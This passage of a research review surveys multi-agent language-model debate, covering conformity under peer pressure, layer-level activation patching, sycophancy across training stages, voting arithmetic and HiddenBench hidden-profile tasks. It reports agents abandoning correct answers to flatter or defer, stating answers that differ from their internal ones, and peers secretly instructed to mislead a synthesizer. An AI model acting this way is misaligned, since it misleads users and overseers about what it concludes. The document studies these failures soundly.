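The scores show that information needed for the correct answer is available inside the model, but not that the agent believes that answer. A model may compute "Spain" whenever it reads about the Sagrada Familia, just as a person who has decided to say "Rome" may still think of Spain on hearing the church's name.

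A score near zero shows even less, because an agent that follows an order may never have worked out its own answer. Ni and Zou had a coordinator order agents to state a given wrong answer regardless of what they believed, and nearly all complied. These agents had no reason to change their minds, yet the bridge scored only 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models. Llama's 0.03 is therefore no evidence that the peers persuaded it. In debates among three unscripted Llama agents, 29 agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one, and their score was 0.20.

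The size of the effect also depends on the cutoff. If the bridge had to be among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.00 for the other three models.

To test whether the retained bridge could still affect the answer, the researchers took agents that had given in and steered them toward the original bridge by adding its direction to their activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely next word in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, too close to be sure of a difference. Steering toward the bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although steering directly toward the original answer worked in all four models. The researchers picked the best steering strength after seeing the results, so the Qwen figures are probably somewhat too high.

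If agents silently retain better answers than they state, a system might do well to count internal readings instead of stated votes. Ni and Zou tried this in debates among three copies of each model. They took the answer that the Jacobian lens ranked highest in each agent as its internal vote. After the first round of discussion, stated votes were at least as accurate in every model:

| Model | Stated votes correct | Internal votes correct |
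|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71% | 69% |

Internal votes were more accurate than stated votes only in Qwen3.6-27B's later rounds, where the accuracy of stated votes fell to 30% and then rose to 44%. Hundreds of the agents in those rounds had switched to answers that no peer had given, so conformity did not cause the drop. Ni and Zou could not explain it.

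Public agreement can also hide false private answers. In discussions described in *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents adopted a falsehood in their private answers but rarely endorsed it in public. An agent's public statements and private answers therefore can't be reliably inferred from each other.

### Where pressure changes the answer

In *Not Just RLHF*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) looked for where in a model a correct answer gets lost. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Ni and Zou tested. They selected 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy that it answered correctly with a probability above 80%. They then showed it short arguments from three other models for the same wrong option, followed by a line stating that all three agreed. Llama switched to the wrong option on 75.75%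 of the questions.

Much of the effect came from the closing line about agreement. Without that line or the models' names, the same arguments changed 35.75% of the answers, and adding back only the line raised this to 81%. A bare sentence asserting the wrong answer, with no arguments, changed 64%, in line with Hu and Qu's results for unattributed text.

To find where the change happens, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model once on the question alone and once with the peers' arguments, then copied the activations of one layer from the first run into the second. If this restores the right answer, the harmful change happened at or before that layer. Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. The right answer began to return at layer 14, and from layer 18 onward copying restored about 97% of its lost probability. The harmful change therefore happens between roughly layers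 14 and 18 of the model's 32. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave almost the same result.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also divided the activations into features, patterns that respond to recognizable kinds of content. Under pressure, features that normally respond to humanities questions became weaker. On a subset of 50 questions, restoring the 100 most altered features to their usual strength cut the probability of the peers' answer by 21.9 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from features that the pressure had weakened, and very little from those it had strengthened. But the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5 points and the rest went to other wrong options, so weakened features are at best part of the explanation.

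The two studies partly agree on Llama. The damage is complete by about layer 18, and Ni and Zou, who read layers 17 to 23, found almost no trace of the bridge in agents that gave in with their earlier answer in view. The studies differ on how general the loss is. Ni and Zou could still read the bridge in the three other models, and in Llama when they hid its earlier answer, so pressure does not always suppress the steps behind the right answer. The results may differ partly because Kumarappan and Mujoo tracked the final answer and Ni and Zou tracked an earlier step, since a model can lose the answer "Madrid" and still represent the step "Spain".

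Both studies also found that a model responds strongly to text that appears to be its own. When Kumarappan and Mujoo moved the peers' arguments from a user message into messages marked as the model's earlier replies, the share of lost answers rose from 75.75% to 97.75% for Llama and from 8.3% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A multi-agent system could have the same effect if its code pastes other agents' replies into messages marked as the model's own.

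A single peer with the right answer was the most effective remedy. When one of the three peers argued for the correct option, Llama gave in on 5.25% of the questions instead of 75.75%. When that peer only disagreed and stated the correct answer, without giving reasons, the share was still only 13.25%. An instruction to be skeptical of other models' claims worked almost as well against the original prompt, but against the bare sentence it lowered the share only from 64% to 50.25%.

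The remedy depends on someone having the right answer and stating it. Kumarappan and Mujoo wrote the dissenter's part from the answer key, which a real system does not have. Their result also suggests that when an agent gives in and keeps its disagreement to itself, the group loses the one dissent that might have kept the next agent from giving in too.

The setup was otherwise far from a real debate. The prompt in the main tests ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced the model to pick a letter immediately. Without that ending, four unanimous peers changed 68% of the answers instead of 80%, judging from the activations, and telling the model to be skeptical had almost no effect.

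### Whether preference training causes conformity

A common explanation for conformity among agents is that developers train models to please users. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example replies. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people comparing replies like being told they are right, the model may learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Such a model might also defer to other agents.

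Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this argument in mathematical form. When raters on balance favor replies that affirm a user's false view, the reward used to train the model will also be higher for agreement, and training then makes agreement more common. The argument shows how preference training can increase the tendency to agree, but not that the tendency begins there.

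Kumarappan and Mujoo tested that by repeating their experiment on base models from four families. They compared each base model with its trained version on questions that both could answer, using three kinds of peer pressure. The base model gave in at least as often as the trained model in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral models. With Qwen2.5-7B, arguments presented as the model's own earlier replies changed 92.0% of the base model's answers and 37.9% of the trained model's. They conclude that the vulnerability comes from pretraining and that later training partly reduces it.

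The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Models show the behavior without preference training, so that training cannot be necessary for it. But the behavior may not be conformity. A base model continues text, and an answer that the prompt gives four times is a likely continuation.

The second half is less secure, since a trained model may give in less often only because it starts out more certain. Suppose peers' claims multiply the odds of a wrong answer by 20. A model that favored the right answer by 4 to 1 will switch, and one that favored it by 99 to 1 will not, even though the claims shifted the odds by the same factor in both. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured initial certainty separately from the influence of claims in 13 versions of open models.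 Training after the base stage made the lead of the first answer over the second two to twenty times larger on a logarithmic scale, but it did not generally make a claim in the prompt less influential.

They also found that base models already deferred to a claim placed before the question, and ranked sources in nearly the same order as their trained versions did, with a professor above an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

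This explains much of the disagreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the peers' claims before their model had answered, and base models defer in that situation. In a debate, an agent has usually stated an answer before it meets opposition, which is closer to the situation where training made models less steadfast. The distinction may also help explain Llama's 90% in Ni and Zou's study. Llama was the only model they tested in a chat format, with its first answer as its own message and the peers' objections in a user's reply.

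Training after the base stage includes both fine-tuning on example replies and preference training, and Yao and colleagues found that preference training had different effects in two model families. In the Tülu 3 models, agents gave up their answers most readily after fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 models, both stages made it worse.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared sycophancy across training stages in three series of open models, including Tülu 3, using tests of factual answers, opinions and personal advice. After fine-tuning on examples, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But other companies' preference-trained models had written many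 of the example replies, so some of the influence of preference training may have entered during fine-tuning.

Different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised OLMo 3's scores by only two to four points. Using a different measure, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the same stage more than doubled the model's rate of sycophantic agreement. They could predict the increase from the sycophancy of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected replies. A model can thus become more sycophantic by training on comparisons that have nothing to do with agreeing.

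None of these training studies had agents debate one another. Together with the results from base models, however, they suggest that changing preference training alone is unlikely to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. Before preference training begins, models already defer to claims in their prompts, and some have learned from training on example replies to back down when challenged.

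## When a majority should be followed and when overruled

B makes a mistake when it drops its diagnosis because three other agents disagree, but deferring to a majority often works. An answer that several agents reached separately is more likely to be right than one held by a single agent. Simple probability shows how much more likely, and how strong the minority's evidence must be before a group should overrule the majority.

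### What a majority is worth

Suppose five agents choose between two options. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right 83.7% of the time. With eleven such agents the figure is 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem.

A majority is more likely to be right when its margin is larger. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favor by 70/30, or 2.33, and each vote against it divides them by the same number.

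| Vote | How often it occurs | Odds that the majority is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 44% | 2.33 to 1 | 70.0% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% |
| 5–0 | 17% | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |

A group should overrule a majority only if other evidence outweighs these odds. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the minority is right than if the majority is. The ratio must exceed 2.33 to overrule a 3–2 majority and 12.7 to overrule a 4–1 majority.

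The cortisol value in the medical example could be strong enough to overrule the majority. Suppose a value that low is 80 times as likely with adrenal insufficiency as with a stomach infection. A's vote already reflects the value, so including both would count the same evidence twice. Without A's vote, three agents favor the infection and one opposes it, which makes the odds 5.4 to 1 for the infection. Adding the cortisol value changes the odds to almost 15 to 1 for adrenal insufficiency.

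A majority is more likely to be right when there are more options, because independent agents that are wrong will often choose different wrong answers. If there are four options and each of the three wrong ones gets 10% of the answers, a 3–2 majority is right about 87% of the time. On a two-option question, however, if agents are usually wrong, the majority is right less often than a single agent. If each of five agents is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

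### Five agents that are worth one

Agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training data, tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, five identical agents always give the same answer. Every vote is then 5–0, and the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single agent.

For the cases in between, suppose all five agents give the same answer on some share of questions and answer independently on the rest. The shared answer is right 70% of the time.

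| Questions with one common answer | Majority right | Unanimous vote right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 87.3% |
| 50% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| All | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The majority's accuracy falls slowly, but unanimity loses most of its value as evidence almost immediately. If only one question in ten produces a common answer, a unanimous vote is wrong about one time in 8 instead of one in 70.

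Shared errors can also make the minority in a split vote more likely to be right. Suppose that C, D and E run on one model and always give the same answer, while A and B answer independently. If A and B lose 3–2, they are still right 70% of the time, because their two independent votes are set against three that count as only one.

Sometimes most agents are wrong because the question has a tempting wrong answer. Suppose agents are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where such an answer misleads most of them. Each agent is then right 70% of the time overall, and five of them reach 78.0% by voting. Adding more agents can never bring the group above 80%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

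### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

If agents can share errors from the start, discussion might be a way to correct them. The martingale result of Choi and colleagues implies that on average it is not, and the proof is short. Let *a* be an agent's weight on the right answer and *s* the sum of its weights, so that its belief in the right answer is *p* = *a*/*s*. If it reads *n* replies, its own included, and *c* of them are right, its new belief is

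(*a* + *c*) / (*s* + *n*)

When every agent holds the same belief *p*, the expected number of right replies is *np*. Since *a* equals *ps*, the expected new belief is (*ps* + *pn*) / (*s* + *n*), which equals *p*. The expected belief remains *p* in every later round.

The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose replies it reads. This is true when identical agents all read one another, when each agent reads only its own replies, or when identical agents form separate groups. It can fail when agents form a line or a ring and read only their neighbors, because some agents then see more correct answers than others. If the agents differ but all read one another, individual beliefs may change, but the group's pooled belief stays constant as long as every agent has the same total weight.

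In the model, debate leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged but makes a vote less accurate, because all the agents have updated on the same replies and their errors are no longer independent. Suppose that five agents start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so that each is right 70% of the time on average, both before and after debate. A vote on their first answers is right 83.7% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 82.6% of the time. If the starting weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the average is still 70%, but each reply has more influence and the accuracy of the vote after debate drops to 78.0%.

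The experiments only partly fit the theory. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on four of the seven question sets, but it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The arithmetic series also starts far below the 81.4% that single agents scored in the same study. If the series begins after the agents' first exchange, that exchange caused most of the drop in arithmetic accuracy, and a martingale doesn't predict such a drop.

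The advantage of voting also depends on the task. With the Qwen model, voting's higher average comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five datasets, voting averaged 69.1%, while two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses averaged 70.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting beat the same form of debate on five of the seven datasets. With three GPT-4 agents, voting immediately and debating first gave scores within about 1.5 points of each other on all four datasets tested.

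The way software extracts agents' answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on GSM8K and debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction rule from Du and colleagues' original debate study, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may therefore have come from the software missing correct answers in the first round.

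The theory suggests that debate helps only if something pushes agents toward right answers. Choi and colleagues tested how much such a push could achieve by using the answer key to stop agents from changing a right answer. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. They also tested two versions that use the majority's answer instead of the answer key. In one, agents that agree with the majority keep their answers, and accuracy was 75.2%. In the other, each agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%, and accuracy was 75.8%. Both were less accurate than a vote without debate, which reached 76.9%.

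### Repetition mistaken for evidence

A year earlier, in 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had offered a less neutral theory, in which debate tends toward whatever the majority already holds. They assume that a model answers by first inferring an underlying concept, such as an interpretation of the question. The probability it assigns to a concept is proportional to a product:

initial probability × fit with the question × fit with reply 1 × … × fit with reply *n*

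Suppose the first two factors favor the right interpretation by 9 to 1, and each of four peers gives a reply that is twice as likely under the wrong one. The four replies multiply the odds of the wrong interpretation by 16, so the agent now favors it by 16 to 9. This is the jury arithmetic again, and it is correct if the four peers are independent. If they are copies of one model that always reply alike, their four replies should count as one, and the right interpretation should still lead by 9 to 2.

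Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar replies grows without limit, the next answer comes to depend only on the concept behind those replies and not on the question. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

Estornell and Liu showed agents eleven prepared replies and varied how many gave a randomly chosen answer. Agents were more likely to repeat that answer when more of the replies gave it. This alone doesn't show a fault, since an agent that trusts its peers should respond the same way.

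They then tried three changes to debate. The first passes on only the replies that differ most from one another, the second passes on only those closest in meaning to the question, and the third has a model list the errors in each reply and rewrite it. With six copies of GPT-3.5 and all three changes, accuracy rose from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The gains were smaller or absent for some other models, and some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone. The main comparison is with ordinary debate, not with a vote on the first answers, so it doesn't show whether the agents needed to debate.

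### Voting and consensus on different tasks

A group can also keep discussing until enough members agree. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents to agree. Three Llama 3 8B agents, each with a different expert role, worked on three sets of knowledge questions and three of reasoning tasks. The table gives the averages for the voting rules and the consensus rules.

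| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a text) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (questions that take several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. They suggest that the repeated checks in consensus catch factual errors, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. The evidence for using voting on reasoning tasks is thin, because its advantage comes from two of the three reasoning datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, voting's advantage also depends on the question, since consensus did better when the text contained no answer.

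Some of the differences in the table may come from the length of the discussion, as well as from how each rule counted agreement. Agents could not vote until the third round, so votes took 3.4 rounds on average, while consensus took 1.4. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which lets agents support any number of answers, because agents often supported all of them and reached no decision in 59% of cases.

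In separate tests on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall slightly with more rounds before the vote. Performance rose by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before reading the others'. Both results fit the jury arithmetic, in which additional votes help only to the extent that they are independent.

### Learning when to overturn a vote

None of these rules can identify which majorities are wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to do this from the record of a debate. The three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They answered alone, then debated for two rounds, and had to state each time whether they had changed their answer and why. Of 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, 686 ended in a 2–1 split. The dissenting agent was right in 175 of these splits (25.5%), and following it in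 only those cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

The classifier uses 22 signals from each debate:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout, whether each side added new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers at the start. Two of them, the final margin and the number of final answers, are the same in every 2–1 split and so cannot help.
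- Eight come from GPT-4o, which rates both sides' reasoning without seeing the right answer. It notes, for example, whether the minority found an error and how many agents changed sides without giving a real reason.

LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, uses these signals to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The system overturns the vote when this probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues divided the 686 split votes into five parts and predicted each part with a classifier trained on the other four. For each benchmark, they chose the threshold that gave the largest net gain while leaving at least 95% of correct majorities in place.

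The system overturned 48 majority votes. It corrected 39 of the 175 cases in which the minority was right (22.3%) and wrongly overturned nine of the 511 in which the majority was right (1.8%), a net gain of 30 correct answers, or 1.71 percentage points.

Likelihood ratios explain why it gained while other methods lost. The majority was right in 511 splits and the minority in 175, so the odds against the minority were 2.92 to 1. A method gains only if its signal has a likelihood ratio above 2.92. The table gives each method's ratio, calculated from the number of votes it overturned.

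| Method | Right minorities rescued | Right majorities overturned | Likelihood ratio | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 1.0 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge of the whole debate | 70 | 94 | 2.2 | −1.37 |
| Logistic regression on the same signals | 24 | 12 | 5.8 | +0.68 |
| Best single signal | 7 | 3 | 6.8 | +0.23 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 12.7 | +1.71 |

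GPT-4o recovered more correct minority answers than any other selective method, but its verdicts were too weak to justify overruling the majority. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The comparison was also uneven because GPT-4o had to rule on every split, while the classifier could keep the majority answer unless its score was high.

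The reported gain is probably too high because He and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same predictions that they used to measure it. A threshold that overturns almost no majority answers gives a result close to zero, so picking the best one for each benchmark makes a loss unlikely. The gains on all six benchmarks are therefore less impressive than they seem, and on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the gain was one answer. With a single threshold for all benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points, but they chose that threshold after seeing the results too. Repeating the training with 20 random seeds always gave a gain, but every run was tested on the same questions.

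The scores are also not reliable as probabilities. A wrong reversal lowers accuracy as much as a right one raises it, so if the scores were accurate probabilities, any score above 50% should be enough to overturn a vote. But a single threshold produced a gain only when set at 61% or higher, and the thresholds for the separate benchmarks ranged from 60% to 94%. Finding the right threshold for a new kind of question would require a set of split votes with known answers.

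How well the signals work depends on the subject. On GSM8K, all 11 reversals were correct, perhaps because a minority that points out a calculation error leaves clear traces in the debate. Seven of the nine wrong reversals came from science and mathematics questions in MMLU, where several wrong minorities had argued persistently and with apparent independence. Signals about how the agents argued were the most useful. Used alone, they produced a gain of 1.25 points. The system still gained 1.43 points without GPT-4o's ratings.

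The system also intervenes only when agents disagree. The reported totals imply that the group was right on about 792 of the 1,068 questions without a 2–1 split, or 74.2%, almost the same as the 74.5% for majorities in split votes. If errors were independent and each question had two options, unanimous answers should have been right about 96% of the time. The totals also imply that one side was right in every split, which is odd for questions with four or five options. If some majorities counted as right were in fact wrong, unanimous answers did better than 74.2%. Even so, most of the group's errors probably occurred on questions where there was no dissenting answer to rescue.

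### Changing who reads whom

A system can try to keep wrong answers from spreading instead of correcting the vote at the end. In *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a trained controller called DEAR decides after each round which replies each agent will read. With three agents, it makes six yes-or-no decisions, one for each pairing of a reader with another agent.

DEAR converts the agents' conclusions and reasoning into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are for each pair of agents. From these similarities, it computes how strongly each agent leans toward each peer and how uncertain that agent is. One small network then selects the replies, and another adjusts how much randomness each agent uses in its next answer. The researchers trained both networks by rewarding them when the final answer was correct, and left the language models unchanged.

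On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B agents averaged 72.3% with DEAR, 65.3% with ordinary debate and 65.2% with a vote. On four sets of other questions, the figures were 73.7%, 65.5% and 68.2%. The networks had trained on only one set of each kind, so most of the gain carried over to new questions. DEAR used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, but more than twice as many as a vote. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR also beat ordinary debate, by 13.3 points on mathematics and 6.6 on other questions. That comparison did not include a plain vote.

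These results suggest that debate can beat a vote when agents read selectively. They don't contradict the martingale theorem, which covers debates in which identical agents all read one another. Wu, Song and colleagues propose that DEAR works by protecting correct minorities, but this is less clear, because their main results give accuracy, not the number of correct minority answers that survive. The controller also measures only how alike the replies are, which can be the same for a right majority and a wrong one. When the researchers removed parts of the system, the choice of replies mattered most, but the control of randomness also contributed.

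### One agent that decides after reading the others

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied what sways a synthesizer when it chooses the group's answer. The synthesizer read one reply from each of five peers. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong option, and the rest answered honestly. The table shows the synthesizer's accuracy on social science questions from MMLU-Pro when all six agents ran on the same model.

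| Model | Alone | 0 wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 51.0 | 35.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 44.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.0 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 17.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed with one or two misleading peers but dropped once they formed a majority. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, followed the same pattern on questions about race and ethnicity that did not contain enough information to answer. It correctly identified them as unanswerable 98.6% of the time with two misleading peers, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

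An agent that takes its peers to be honest and independent is not necessarily wrong to follow three out of five. The prompt also encouraged this by requesting an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and forbidding an explanation. Questions whose text contained the answer give stronger evidence of a fault. On those about gender, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 83.4% with honest peers to 65.1% with two misleading ones, although the honest peers still outnumbered them.

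Ko and colleagues also varied which model wrote the misleading peers' replies. The deciding agent did not know which model had written a reply, so it could judge expertise only from the text. With three misleading peers, a Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the peers also ran on Qwen2.5-7B, 25.2% when they ran on GPT-4o and 22.6% when they ran on Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B misled the agent more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally stronger, so similarity to the deciding agent's own style may matter as well as skill.

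A longer misleading argument was not always as harmful as an additional opponent. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was about ten points lower on questions about gender and race whose text contained the answer, but less than two points lower in every MMLU-Pro subject group.

The style of misleading peers' replies lowered accuracy only for the larger Qwen model. When three misleading peers stressed their expertise or presented formal arguments, its accuracy fell further than in the neutral condition in all MMLU-Pro subject groups. On questions without enough information, appeals to expertise, logic or emotion lowered its score by up to seven points. The smaller model was unaffected or did slightly better. These comparisons may understate the influence of style, because the researchers told all the misleading peers to be persuasive,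 including those in the neutral condition. In a real system, requiring replies of equal length would remove the influence of length, but an agent could still give too much weight to a well-written wrong answer.

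## Facts that no agent mentions

In the medical example, A may never mention the cortisol value. Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions, to measure how well language-model agents bring out such facts. Each decision is a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone has favor a wrong option and facts known to only one agent each reveal the right one. Stasser and Titus gave their student groups the same kind of task.

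### Three routes out of a village

In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village before heavy rain returns. All four know the same seven facts about the three possible destinations:

- A bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready.
- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a school has room but little privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails.

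On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each agent also knows one fact that the others lack:

| Agent | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck. |

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two mean that a fire blocks the tunnel. The driveway to North Hill is the only route left.

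Each private fact reveals little by itself. A river below the bridge sounds safe, and agent 4 cannot tell which road the fire is on. The agents also don't know that their information differs, so none has an obvious reason to think the group needs its fact.

### Making and filtering the tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies of human groups, and had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates for the rest. Their instructions required shared facts that point to a particular wrong option, one private fact per agent, and a correct answer that becomes uncertain if any private fact is missing.

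GPT-4.1 agents then voted without discussion on each of the 200 candidate tasks, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts divided. The researchers kept the 57 tasks on which the agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with divided facts.

In the main test, the agents vote, take turns sending messages of one or two sentences, and vote again. The score is the share of agents whose final vote is right.

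### Results for models and people

Across 15 models made by OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups with the facts divided among agents averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Guessing at random would score about 33%, since most tasks have three options. Before discussion, the agents scored 8% to 22%, depending on the model, because the facts they shared favored a wrong answer. Discussion helped most models, but on average it only raised their scores to about the level of guessing.

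Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Discussion raised its agents' score from 21.7% to 67.1%, still far below the 98.1% the model scored with all the facts. Discussion made no difference for GPT-5 Nano. A model that was good at the tasks alone could still do badly in a group. After discussion, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was 75 points below its score with all the facts. In the transcripts, agents from the most successful models remarked when a point was new to them and asked for missing facts, while agents from weaker models agreed on an answer before sharing their private facts.

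Li and colleagues also gave three tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who discussed them in a 15-minute online chat.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

When given all the facts, people did worse than GPT-4.1, but they did better in groups. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between their first and last columns, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. Three tasks provide little evidence about people and models in general, but the comparison suggests that pooling facts and reasoning from them are separate skills.

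### Finding where the facts get lost

A group can fail because its agents don't state their private facts, or because they state them and nobody puts them together. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Summarizing secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
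| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |

With forced disclosure, the software adds everything an agent knows to its first message. Agents then score over 90%, which shows that they can combine the facts once they have them. The main problem in ordinary discussions is therefore that agents don't mention the facts.

The secretary is an extra agent that summarizes the discussion after each round. It can only repeat what the other agents have said, which may be why it helped GPT-4.1 so little. Gemini's much larger gain suggests that its agents stated more of the facts than GPT-4.1's did but needed a reminder to use them.

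The exchange-then-decide procedure starts with two rounds in which each agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also improved, from 4.3% to 74.3%.

This procedure suits hidden profiles especially well. The shared facts favor the leading option, so an agent that needs a reason against it is likely to find one in its private fact. If the shared facts favored the right option, the same request could turn agents against that option. All 18 tasks are hidden profiles, so the test doesn't measure how often that would happen.

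The table's scores for ordinary discussion are also low compared with those on all 65 tasks, where GPT-4.1 scored about 34% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%. The table therefore probably overstates how much each remedy would add on the full benchmark. The evidence from forced disclosure doesn't depend on the comparison with ordinary discussion, because the scores under forced disclosure are close to perfect.

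Instructions alone helped less. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% in ordinary discussion, 36.7% when the researchers told them that their information differed, and 46.7% when they told them to share everything. The usual limit of one or two sentences per message may have lowered the last figure, since each agent had eight facts to share in the evacuation task. Telling the agents to cooperate or to reason step by step made almost no difference. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, though with so few tasks the final drop could be due to chance.

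### Appointed dissenters and larger groups

Another possible remedy is to tell some agents to disagree. Li and colleagues tried this with five models, again on three tasks:

| Model | No dissenters | Two of four agents | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
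| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% |

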